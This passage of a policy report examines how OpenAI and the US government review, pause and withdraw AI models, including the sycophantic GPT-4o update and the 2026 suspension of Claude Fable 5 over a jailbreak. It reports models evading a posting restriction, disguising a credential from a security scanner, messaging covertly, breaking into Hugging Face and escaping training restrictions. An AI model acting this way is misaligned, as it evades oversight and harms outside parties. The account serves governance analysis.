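NHTSA is better placed here than it was with Autopilot, because it can judge whether a car meets an equipment standard without collecting evidence from hundreds of crashes. Questions about how the taxis drive still go through the slower process. In September someone petitioned NHTSA to investigate Tesla's robotaxis for speeding in school zones. According to NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), the petitioner supplied links to three videos as evidence, and the agency must now decide whether to grant the request.

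The fleet is also still small enough to withdraw without much disruption. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) puts the number of Cybercabs at about 1,000, and Tesla plans to add cars and locations gradually.

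## OpenAI: reviews around release, and withdrawing a model people use

California could take Cruise's taxis off the road because the company needed permits to run them. OpenAI needed no permit to release ChatGPT in November 2022, so any review beforehand was up to the company and its partners. Over the next four years, OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model in two very different ways, then began requiring a review before its own employees could use a new model.

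### ChatGPT and GPT-4 in 2022

A nonprofit board controlled OpenAI in 2022 and could overrule its managers. Helen Toner, then a director, told the TED AI Show podcast in 2024 that nobody had told the board about ChatGPT before its launch and that directors learned of it from Twitter. The managers had some excuse, since developers could already buy access to similar models and the company thought of ChatGPT as a research preview. But ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million users within about two months, and by then a director with doubts would have had to ask OpenAI to take it away from them.

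OpenAI also ran a Deployment Safety Board jointly with Microsoft, its largest investor. In late 2022 Microsoft reportedly tested an early version of GPT-4, OpenAI's next model, on Bing search users in India without the joint board's approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the test to The New York Times in 2024, and Microsoft at first disputed his account. Keach Hagey writes in *The Optimist* (2025), her biography of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that OpenAI's directors heard about the test from an employee who stopped one of them after a meeting. She also writes that Altman had told them the joint board had approved three GPT-4 features, but when Toner asked for the paperwork, she found that the board had approved only one.

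The joint board was supposed to decide before deployment, so a model should have stayed out of use until the board agreed. But if Microsoft could start a test without asking the board, the test could go ahead even if the board said nothing.

In November 2023 the directors used their strongest power and fired Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned within five days, and Toner left the board. The directors were judging a chief executive, not a model, but anyone who blocks an important model at OpenAI has to consider how the same employees and investors would react.

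### The flattering update

GPT-4o became ChatGPT's main model in May 2024. In July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the safety testing into about a week and planned the launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, praised their poor ideas, and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained how the update had passed review.

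Automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding looked good. So did an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users given the new version with those of people using the old one. None of the tests required for release measured flattery. Some expert testers, who assessed the model by talking to it, said it felt slightly off. OpenAI gave the test results more weight than these vague complaints and released the new version.

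The A/B test was badly suited to catching this fault, because it measured whether users approved of the model, and people often like being flattered. OpenAI had also trained the model partly to win that approval. It had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, and it thinks this weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday night it had enough evidence to change the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began returning all users to the previous version, which took about a day.

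Afterwards OpenAI said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if it could not measure the problem precisely and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised tests for sycophancy and an early trial for users willing to give feedback. The first change matters most. Testers' unease had to outweigh the numbers in April, but under the new policy it can hold up a launch by itself, although OpenAI still decides how much unease is enough.

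### Removing GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT. Many users protested. Some had built their work around GPT-4o, and others missed its warmth and wrote as if they had lost a friend. Within about a day Altman said that paying subscribers would get GPT-4o back. He later called the sudden removal a mistake and promised plenty of notice if OpenAI ever retired the model.

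That notice came on 29 January 2026 and gave users about two weeks. OpenAI said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that it had used their feedback to make its newer models warmer and easier to customise. Given ChatGPT's size, that could still be hundreds of thousands of people. Users protested again, but OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February.

| | April 2025 | August 2025 | February 2026 |
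|---|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI withdrew | One update to GPT-4o | GPT-4o | GPT-4o |
| Time in use | A few days | 15 months | 21 months |
| What users got instead | The version they had before | GPT-5 | Newer models with adjustable personalities |
| Notice | None | None | About two weeks |
| Result | Final | Partly reversed within days | Final |

All three withdrawals were technically simple because the model ran on OpenAI's own computers. In April, users had not had time to depend on the update, many disliked it, and the rollback restored a familiar version. By August, people had been using GPT-4o for more than a year, and GPT-5 behaved differently. Many of those who objected were paying users, so OpenAI risked losing revenue as well as upsetting them.

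Users who relied on GPT-4o for company also lost something when it was withdrawn. But the agreeable manner that attached people to the model was one of the reasons it was risky. Starting in August 2025, several families sued OpenAI, alleging that conversations with GPT-4o had contributed to relatives' suicides, which OpenAI disputed. A safety committee that wanted to withdraw the model because of this risk would have faced opposition from many of the people it was trying to protect.

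OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August for reasons other than safety, so the reversal does not show that it would have abandoned a safety decision under the same pressure. The February retirement suggests how an operator can make a late withdrawal easier. By then OpenAI had offered a closer substitute, most users had moved to it, and the rest knew when GPT-4o would be retired.

### The Safety and Security Committee

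OpenAI created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 to advise its board. According to Fortune (2024), the members included Altman, who would help judge his own company's safeguards. That September, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the committee would become an independent oversight body of the board. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, became its chair.

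The April 2025 version of OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the *Preparedness Framework*, sets out the order of decisions. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different departments, recommends which safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and the committee oversees that decision.

The committee's power grew in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, let this go ahead in return for a list of commitments. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by advocacy groups critical of the restructuring, goes through them:

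- The committee belongs to the nonprofit, which still appoints the company's directors.
- It can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, and this includes halting a model's release.
- Its chair may not sit on the company's board but can observe the board's meetings.
- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission of making AI benefit humanity, and not shareholders' financial interests.

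Under the last of these, directors are to ignore the operator's private losses. In the worked example, those losses led a reviewer to leave a harmful system running.

In May 2026, Kolter testified about how the committee had used its power, in a lawsuit brought against OpenAI by Elon Musk, one of its founders. He said the committee had formally requested a delay twice. It had also delayed models "many other times" by asking for more information before its final review, and he said nobody had pushed back. Requesting information can delay a model only before release, because people can keep using a released model while OpenAI prepares its answer.

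There are several reasons to doubt how independent the committee is. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that it had its own staff. In September, Kolter was the only nonprofit board member known not to sit on the company's board. Two directors who joined both boards in July run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. Tech Brew, summarising a New Yorker investigation, reported that Altman's allies had filled the board that could once dismiss him.

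The contract that gives the committee its approval right is also secret, and OpenAI has not said publicly what counts as a "safety and security" matter. The term clearly covers a model that helps someone build a weapon, but it might not cover one that flatters people, as the April update did, even though that was the release OpenAI most obviously needed to stop. It is unclear whether the power to halt a release would let the committee withdraw a model already in use.

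Even so, a committee with the legal right to refuse a release is a large improvement on directors who learned of a launch from Twitter. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, reports that the committee has the final decision on releasing new models. Releases can also meet obstacles from outside the company. In 2026, the US government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6.

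Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training models from human feedback, joined the nonprofit's board and the committee on 9 September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He asked outsiders to judge the company by results they could verify.

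### A model that only employees used

OpenAI's staff use new models for real work before the public does. A committee that can halt a release has no obvious role during this internal deployment, which became a separate point of review in 2026.

The main reason was the model built to work alone for long periods, which OpenAI withdrew from its staff, modified and then partly restored. The model was clearly useful, since it had already disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture, but it was also persistent. In one evaluation, researchers told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but the public contest it was working on asked for entries on GitHub, a website for sharing code. Earlier models had given up, but this one spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions and posted its entry on GitHub.

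Another time the model disguised a login credential so that a security scanner would not recognise it. OpenAI concluded that each step a model takes can look acceptable even when the whole sequence leads to something nobody would approve. The company's existing tests were designed for shorter tasks.

Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier failures with new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. However, replays do not reproduce the original conditions exactly, and OpenAI assessed the results itself. It did not identify who ordered the pause or who approved restoring access.

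People who favour learning from use can fairly cite this case, but so can people who favour early review, since stopping was easy only because OpenAI had limited how many people used the model. If it had first released the model to everyone who uses ChatGPT, it would have learned the same thing with much worse consequences.

Limited use did not contain all of the model's effects. OpenAI soon closed the GitHub entry, but other contestants had already seen the technique in it, and a series of record-breaking entries cited it. The technique was harmless and useful. If the model had published a password or a dangerous recipe, a pause would not have undone the disclosure.

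### The Hugging Face incident

On 21 July, the day after it published that account, OpenAI disclosed a more serious incident in which its models, during a cybersecurity evaluation, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The evaluation was neither internal deployment nor release, so a review before either would have come too late.

OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop it. Not For Private Gain, drawing largely on OpenAI's own disclosures, gives the sequence:

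1. In May a team noticed that AI agents working on separate tasks were exchanging messages, which they were not supposed to be able to do. The team did not understand the significance.
2. On 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required".
3. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI fixed it and resumed the evaluations on 7 July.
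4. The agents then attacked Hugging Face over a weekend. OpenAI did not realise for about a week that its own models were responsible, and found out only after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

Stopping the evaluation would have been much less disruptive than withdrawing GPT-4o, because no customers were using these models. But it was already running and would continue unless someone saw a strong enough reason to end it, so the ease of stopping would help only if reviewers recognised the problem. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the Safety and Security Committee about the earlier warnings.

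### Pauses in training

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company responded by first pausing work in which its most advanced models could run code or reach the internet. It then examined each kind of work separately and let it resume only if it could do so safely. By 18 August, OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In this part of training, a model improves by trying tasks and receiving scores. The largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while the company gathered more evidence from smaller ones.

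In August, OpenAI also introduced a rule for the most serious alerts from its monitoring system. If the teams on call cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This makes pausing the default, whereas on 27 June staff had needed a reason to stop.

OpenAI lost time and money by pausing, and it could have kept training. The pauses were short, though. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that a forthcoming model, Astra, was the first to reach the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. OpenAI released Astra within days.

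The advocacy groups object that OpenAI had promised to update the Preparedness Framework before any model reached that level, but hadn't. It was therefore choosing Astra's safeguards while preparing to release the model. OpenAI could answer that it began acting on 7 August, when it had only preliminary evidence, and that nobody could have written detailed rules for such a model years earlier. That answer is reasonable, but it doesn't remove a problem that Justice Douglas also worried about with reactors. A company that sets the standard after finishing a model has a strong incentive to choose one the model can meet.

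The second pause followed a smaller incident. On 20 September a model in training found a gap in its restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that the monitoring system detected the activity within 15 minutes and that a person began checking three minutes later. Stopping the job still took two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

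This went much better than July, because OpenAI found the problem itself, on the same day, and nobody reported a break-in. But staff were slow to decide. If the alert was of the most serious kind, they took far longer than the half hour the August rule allowed. OpenAI has since built a central control that cuts off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, but someone still has to give that order.

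### Safety cases

On 28 September, after both pauses had begun, OpenAI published guidelines for reviewing training itself. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that a company should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power, which is a full argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI calls that standard "aspirational" because each new level of AI ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

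卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the procedure:

1. The training team writes the safety case.
2. Another member of staff writes a dissent report, which looks for weaknesses and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to reply.
3. Senior leaders review both. They include the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
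4. The Safety and Security Committee can see the safety case, and auditors get enough access to check it.

If someone later finds a problem that undermines the safety case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI is supposed to have a plan ready for pausing every affected run. The leaders in charge of a run also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews.

The individual vetoes make refusal easier than a majority vote would, but how much they help depends on whether the reviewers think independently. Suppose each of three reviewers has an even chance of noticing a fatal flaw. If they judge independently, at least one will notice it 87.5 percent of the time (1 − 0.5³). If all three rely on the same document and reason about it similarly, they will tend to miss the same things, and the figure could be close to 50 percent. The dissent report should help, provided its writer can criticise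 a colleague's project without suffering for it.

All three leaders work for the company that wants the model, and at least two are responsible for its research. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them, so there is no record yet of anyone using the veto.

### Reviews before staff use and before release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must now pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. 日本時事新聞 explains that the review covers both the model and its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees them. Together with the earlier documents, this gives the following order.

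| Decision | What reviewers consider | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Start or continue a frontier training run | Safety case and dissent report | Each of the senior leaders reviewing it |
| Move from research to staff use | Tests of the model's behaviour and of how easily people can monitor it | Company leadership, with oversight from the committee |
| Move from staff use to release | Wider tests, warnings from staff use and, for the most capable models, outside testing | Company leadership, or the committee by halting the release |

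This staged release begins inside the company, so what OpenAI learns from employees' use can inform the decision to release the model more widely. The review before staff use is valuable because OpenAI gives models much more freedom at that stage, when they can reach the internet, employees' messages, and the company's source code and computer systems. Few people use the model then, but it can do more damage per user than a chatbot on someone's phone.

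Stopping internal use may also become harder. If engineers come to rely on a model to write their code or train its successor, they will resist losing it, as GPT-4o's users did, and they will be closer to the people who decide. The earlier pause in staff access to the long-running model is encouraging, but that model was in limited use, so the pause is little evidence that OpenAI could stop using a model its work depends on.

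The public rules are weaker on internal use. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European law. The framework applies to models OpenAI has released, but only "in some cases" to those it uses internally. The review of a model before staff use it therefore depends mostly on company policy, which OpenAI can change.

OpenAI's capacity to carry out these reviews is also in dispute. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) cited an August Financial Times report that the company had divided the team's work among existing groups. OpenAI said it had not disbanded the team and that research leaders for each type of risk reported to its head of safety.

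Outside assessors could make up for some of this. In September Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems, and in November the company named four participating organisations. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the access much narrower than promised. The assessors can see some internal models and training processes, but none can read the company's Slack. At least one, Apollo Research, must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

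Australia's Ombudsman missed the legal advice on Robodebt for weeks because officials chose what to send him. Assessors who rely on OpenAI to choose their witnesses could similarly miss a warning like the one on 27 June. They also have no veto, so their findings will matter only if the committee or the public acts on them.

OpenAI's main rivals make the decision at similar points. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make it, and they report to the board and to a separate trust that helps choose the directors. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls for a safety case before the external release of a model with certain dangerous abilities and, for some of those abilities, also before large-scale internal use.

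## Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6: a government stop after release and one before

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each decide when their own models are ready for release. In June 2026 the US government intervened twice. It made Anthropic withdraw Claude Fable 5 three days after the public began using it, and two weeks later it asked OpenAI to keep GPT-5.6 from most customers at launch. No statute expressly gave an agency the power to approve AI models. Ten days before the first intervention, President Trump had signed an order that ruled out using it to create a licensing system.

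### Executive Order 14409

The order grew out of alarm about Mythos, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026. Mythos was unusually good at finding flaws in software and combining them into attacks. Anthropic at first gave it only to selected organisations so they could repair their own systems.

In May, Trump was due to sign an order on reviewing such models. In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, the legal scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) write that the White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, after David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, phoned him. Sacks reportedly told Trump that the industry feared a voluntary review would become a licensing system. Frazier and Rozenshtein thought the draft was about as mild as such an order could be. They warned that without a settled process, the White House would have to improvise when a dangerous model appeared, which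 they called "a recipe for overreach".

Trump signed a version of the order on 2 June. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies until 1 August to design a voluntary process:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
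2. A developer may ask whether its model is covered.
3. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government may choose those partners together.

The order adds that nothing in this process authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The review would take place before deployment, but the order gives officials no means of blocking a model that does badly in the tests. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that the scheme would have gaps if major developers declined to take part or if 30 days was too short to find the risks.

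### The release and withdrawal of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5, the public version of its new model Mythos 5, on 9 June. Fable 5 added safeguards. The most important were classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that could help a cyberattack. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of trusted partners.

Fable 5 had gone through a review before release. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours looking for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards, and had found none that worked across a wide range of tasks. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had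 notified the government of the release date several times and that the government had not objected.

But some officials were already worried. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before the launch. Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the government had approved for access to Mythos, and officials suspected that one of them, a South Korean telecoms company, had ties to China.

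On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that the company's researchers had found a jailbreak. The next day officials tried for hours to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. The model had been public for three days by then, though some early reports described the officials' effort as a failed attempt to pause the release.

At 5:21 that afternoon Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person" anywhere, according to the text published by Bloomberg (2026). The rule covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick warned of civil and criminal penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone. Its older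 models stayed available.

### What Amazon's researchers found

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the Amazon report in general terms. The researchers found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

Anthropic replied that many weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the demonstration, including several of its own older models and models from other companies. Security staff do this kind of work every day to repair software. Anthropic had set its classifiers to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and it argued that the jailbreak had unblocked only requests within that margin.

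The company ran these tests itself, but some outsiders agreed. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read the report when Anthropic shared it with her and told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar argument in an open letter.

Sacks disagreed, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). He described the jailbreak as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". An administration official told Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because they were less capable than Mythos.

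Anthropic was describing what the jailbreak had produced, while officials were afraid of what else it might produce from a much stronger model. Weaker models could match the output, which is good evidence that the output was harmless but doesn't show that the same technique would have failed on a more dangerous request. Anthropic said the technique had exposed none of Mythos's special abilities. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, the government never publicly disclosed a specific threat, so outsiders can't compare its evidence with Anthropic's.

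### Conflicting accounts of the order

A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down, without giving details of the threat. Officials describe a longer conversation. In Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), a senior White House official calls the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". By that account, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for more time and information but would not commit to withdrawing the model.

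A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the problem, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Both sides may be right, because Anthropic could have been willing to fix the jailbreak but unwilling to switch the model off first.

The basis for the decision is also disputed. Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the Commerce Department's export controls. S&P Global (2026) reports that he told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He would not confirm or deny that Jassy had raised concerns. When members asked about the analysis, he referred to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. Anthropic wrote on the day of the order that it had received only verbal evidence.

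Lutnick's letter restricted only foreign nationals, but he seems to have wanted the models offline for everyone. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) gives a US official's account of a call that evening, in which Amodei realised the order would do this and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

### The terms of the return

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington. According to the same official, the company wanted to show that it had already solved the problem, but CAISI and the NSA rejected its first changes. Anthropic emphasises that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Both accounts can be true, because safeguards can be strong in general and still let one known technique through.

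On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Mythos 5 to return to a list of approved organisations and to Anthropic's foreign staff, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then several things had changed:

- Anthropic had trained a stricter classifier, which blocks the technique Amazon reported in over 99 percent of cases. An older model answers the blocked requests.
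- The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.
- Anthropic promised the government early access to powerful new models and their safeguards, so that officials could test both before a broad release.
- It agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity.

In a letter quoted by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls "should circumstances change" or if Anthropic broke its commitments.

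The classifier dealt with the original complaint, but the promise of early access went well beyond that complaint by covering models Anthropic had not yet built. The government had the same kind of leverage that business lawyers complained of in merger reviews. However, Anthropic had already worked with the government on testing before release for nearly two years, so only part of the commitment was new.

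Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for judging jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it permits, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. With such a scale, the two sides could have argued about specific scores on 12 June. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's jailbreak would have scored low on the first measure. But a developer benefits from low scores, so the government would need to do its own scoring.

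### The limited release of GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next release to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

OpenAI began the preview on 26 June with about 20 companies. Sam Altman told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that it had agreed to a request to limit access so that it could reach a wider release sooner. It added that this arrangement should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from many people who needed them, including those defending computer systems.

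CAISI tested the models, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 8 July, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light" for a broad launch. A White House official rejected the phrase, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". OpenAI released the models to the public the next day.

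OpenAI could legally have ignored the request, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic’s Mythos* cites a source who said Washington had cautioned OpenAI against releasing the model without approval. In July, a congressman asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next company to come forward. Kessler answered more bluntly that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route.

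The review had some effect on the product. Altman told CNBC that OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). He did not say what they were, so it is hard to tell whether the delay made the models safer. He thought government testing was good "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick".

### Comparing the two stops

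| | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| When the government acted | Three days after release | Just before release |
| Length of the restriction | 19 days | 13 days |
| Who was affected | Every user lost access | About 20 companies had access and everyone else waited |
| Legal basis | A licence requirement under export law, backed by penalties | A request |
| Reason given | National security, without details in the letter | Security testing while agencies built the new framework |
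| Ways to contest it | Apply for a licence, negotiate or sue | Decline the request and risk an order |

The restrictions were similar in length but caused different kinds of disruption. By Anthropic's count, the government had recalled a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", some of whom had started work with it that week. OpenAI's customers had to wait for a model they had never used, and could keep using GPT-5.5 in the meantime.

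Even so, Fable 5 was fairly easy to withdraw for a model already released. Users had had three days to come to depend on it, compared with 15 months for GPT-4o. Anthropic ran the model on servers it controlled and could offer its older models instead. A similar order a year after release would have disrupted far more people's work, and officials might have hesitated to issue it.

The order also changed what would happen if the government did nothing. Before 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Fable 5 would have stayed in use. Afterwards it stayed off until Anthropic satisfied the Commerce Department. California did the same to Cruise when it suspended the company's permits, but it gave its reasons in a public order and told Cruise how to request a hearing.

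The two cases are poor evidence for choosing between early and late review, because the first influenced the second. OpenAI might have declined a mere request if the government had not just taken a rival's model off the market.

### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company that it needs an export licence. The requirement takes effect at once, without notice and comment, and unlike an interim final rule, it need not be made public. Kessler confirmed that other departments had not reviewed this letter either, and said that no such review was required.

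The department had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. It is harder to say whether they can cover a chatbot. Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that someone who uses Fable 5 only sends a question and receives an answer, without ever seeing the model's weights or source code. The department has also written that merely having potential access to a technology is not a release.

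The letter also cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but applied the restriction to every foreign national. The government could answer that foreign laboratories can collect a model's replies in bulk and train their own models on them, so access to the model gives away some of the technology. Anthropic itself has complained about this practice.

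Rozenshtein found the legal basis plausible on its face but doubted that it covered ordinary use of a model. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if existing law clearly covered it. Charlie Bullock of the research institute LawAI told Fortune that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Another company, Legion Legaltech, sued over the order on 23 June, a week before the government lifted the controls.

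Anthropic obeyed anyway, within five hours. It faced prosecution if it defied the letter, and going to court might have left it without its best product for months. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public. The Commerce Department could clearly make Anthropic stop but may not have had the authority to do so, which is the opposite of the hospital committee's problem.

Export controls may not work as well next time. The order cut off Americans only because Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so a developer that could check would be free to keep serving them. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, objects that export controls work only where there is a physical point at which to enforce them. Anthropic's servers were such a point, but there would have been none if the company had published the model's weights.

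### Whether the government was right to act

*Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, by the law firm Centre Law Group, sets out the case for stopping the possible export first and settling the technical merits later. If a jailbreak did open up the strongest hacking model available, attackers could do lasting damage within days.

To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose losing the model for a day does its users 1 unit of harm, while a dangerous jailbreak would do 50 units a day. Officials should then stop the model if the chance that the jailbreak is dangerous exceeds 2 percent. On 12 June, with only Amazon's report and a few hours to study it, they might reasonably have put the chance at 5 percent. The expected harm from leaving the model available would then be 2.5 units a day, compared with 1 from stopping it. If a few days of testing reduced the chance to 1 percent,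 the expected harm would fall to 0.5 units a day, and they should let the model return.

The first few days of the shutdown are therefore easier to defend than all 19. How much longer it should have lasted depends on the government's test results, which are not public.

Critics object mainly to how the government acted. *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, complains that the administration created the worst version of a licensing system, one both arbitrary and "post-hoc". The article accepts that dangerous models probably need government oversight. Amodei had called for the government to be able to block such models only days before he received Lutnick's letter, though he wanted outside assessment and protection against political favouritism.

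The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, goes further in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It argues that the programme is voluntary in name only, because companies have seen what happens to one that refuses a request. It warns that a president could secretly give early access to his own party and deny it to the other, or hold back a model made by a company he dislikes. It also concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same.

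The suspicion of favouritism had some basis. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then celebrated the export controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right. A White House official told Axios that the two disputes were unrelated. The request to OpenAI, which was on much better terms with the administration, partly supports that claim because it suggests that officials were worried about powerful models in general, though OpenAI was not given an order as Anthropic was.

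Companies may also share less, and review after deployment depends on someone being willing to report the problems that use reveals. Amazon reported its findings to Anthropic and the government, and the next day a product in which Amazon had a large financial interest went offline. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, quoted by Fortune (2026), warned that this could make AI companies less open with the government.

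The Atlantic Council proposes keeping the government's power to restrict models but limiting how it is used. The government would publish its criteria for restricting a model, and the Commerce Department could act only on a written finding by CAISI. Congress would see the evidence within 48 hours. An emergency order would expire after 30 days unless the government renewed it with new evidence.

The expiry date is the most useful of these, because officials would have to justify a long shutdown instead of leaving the company to negotiate an end to it. It would not have shortened this shutdown, which ended after 19 days. The Council would also require a finding of "broad, ongoing harm" before an emergency order. That seems too strict for a hacking tool, since officials would have to wait until the attacks had begun. A finding that serious harm was likely and imminent would be a more sensible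 requirement. Congress could set that standard if it passes one of the bills that would put these powers into law.

### The unpublished framework

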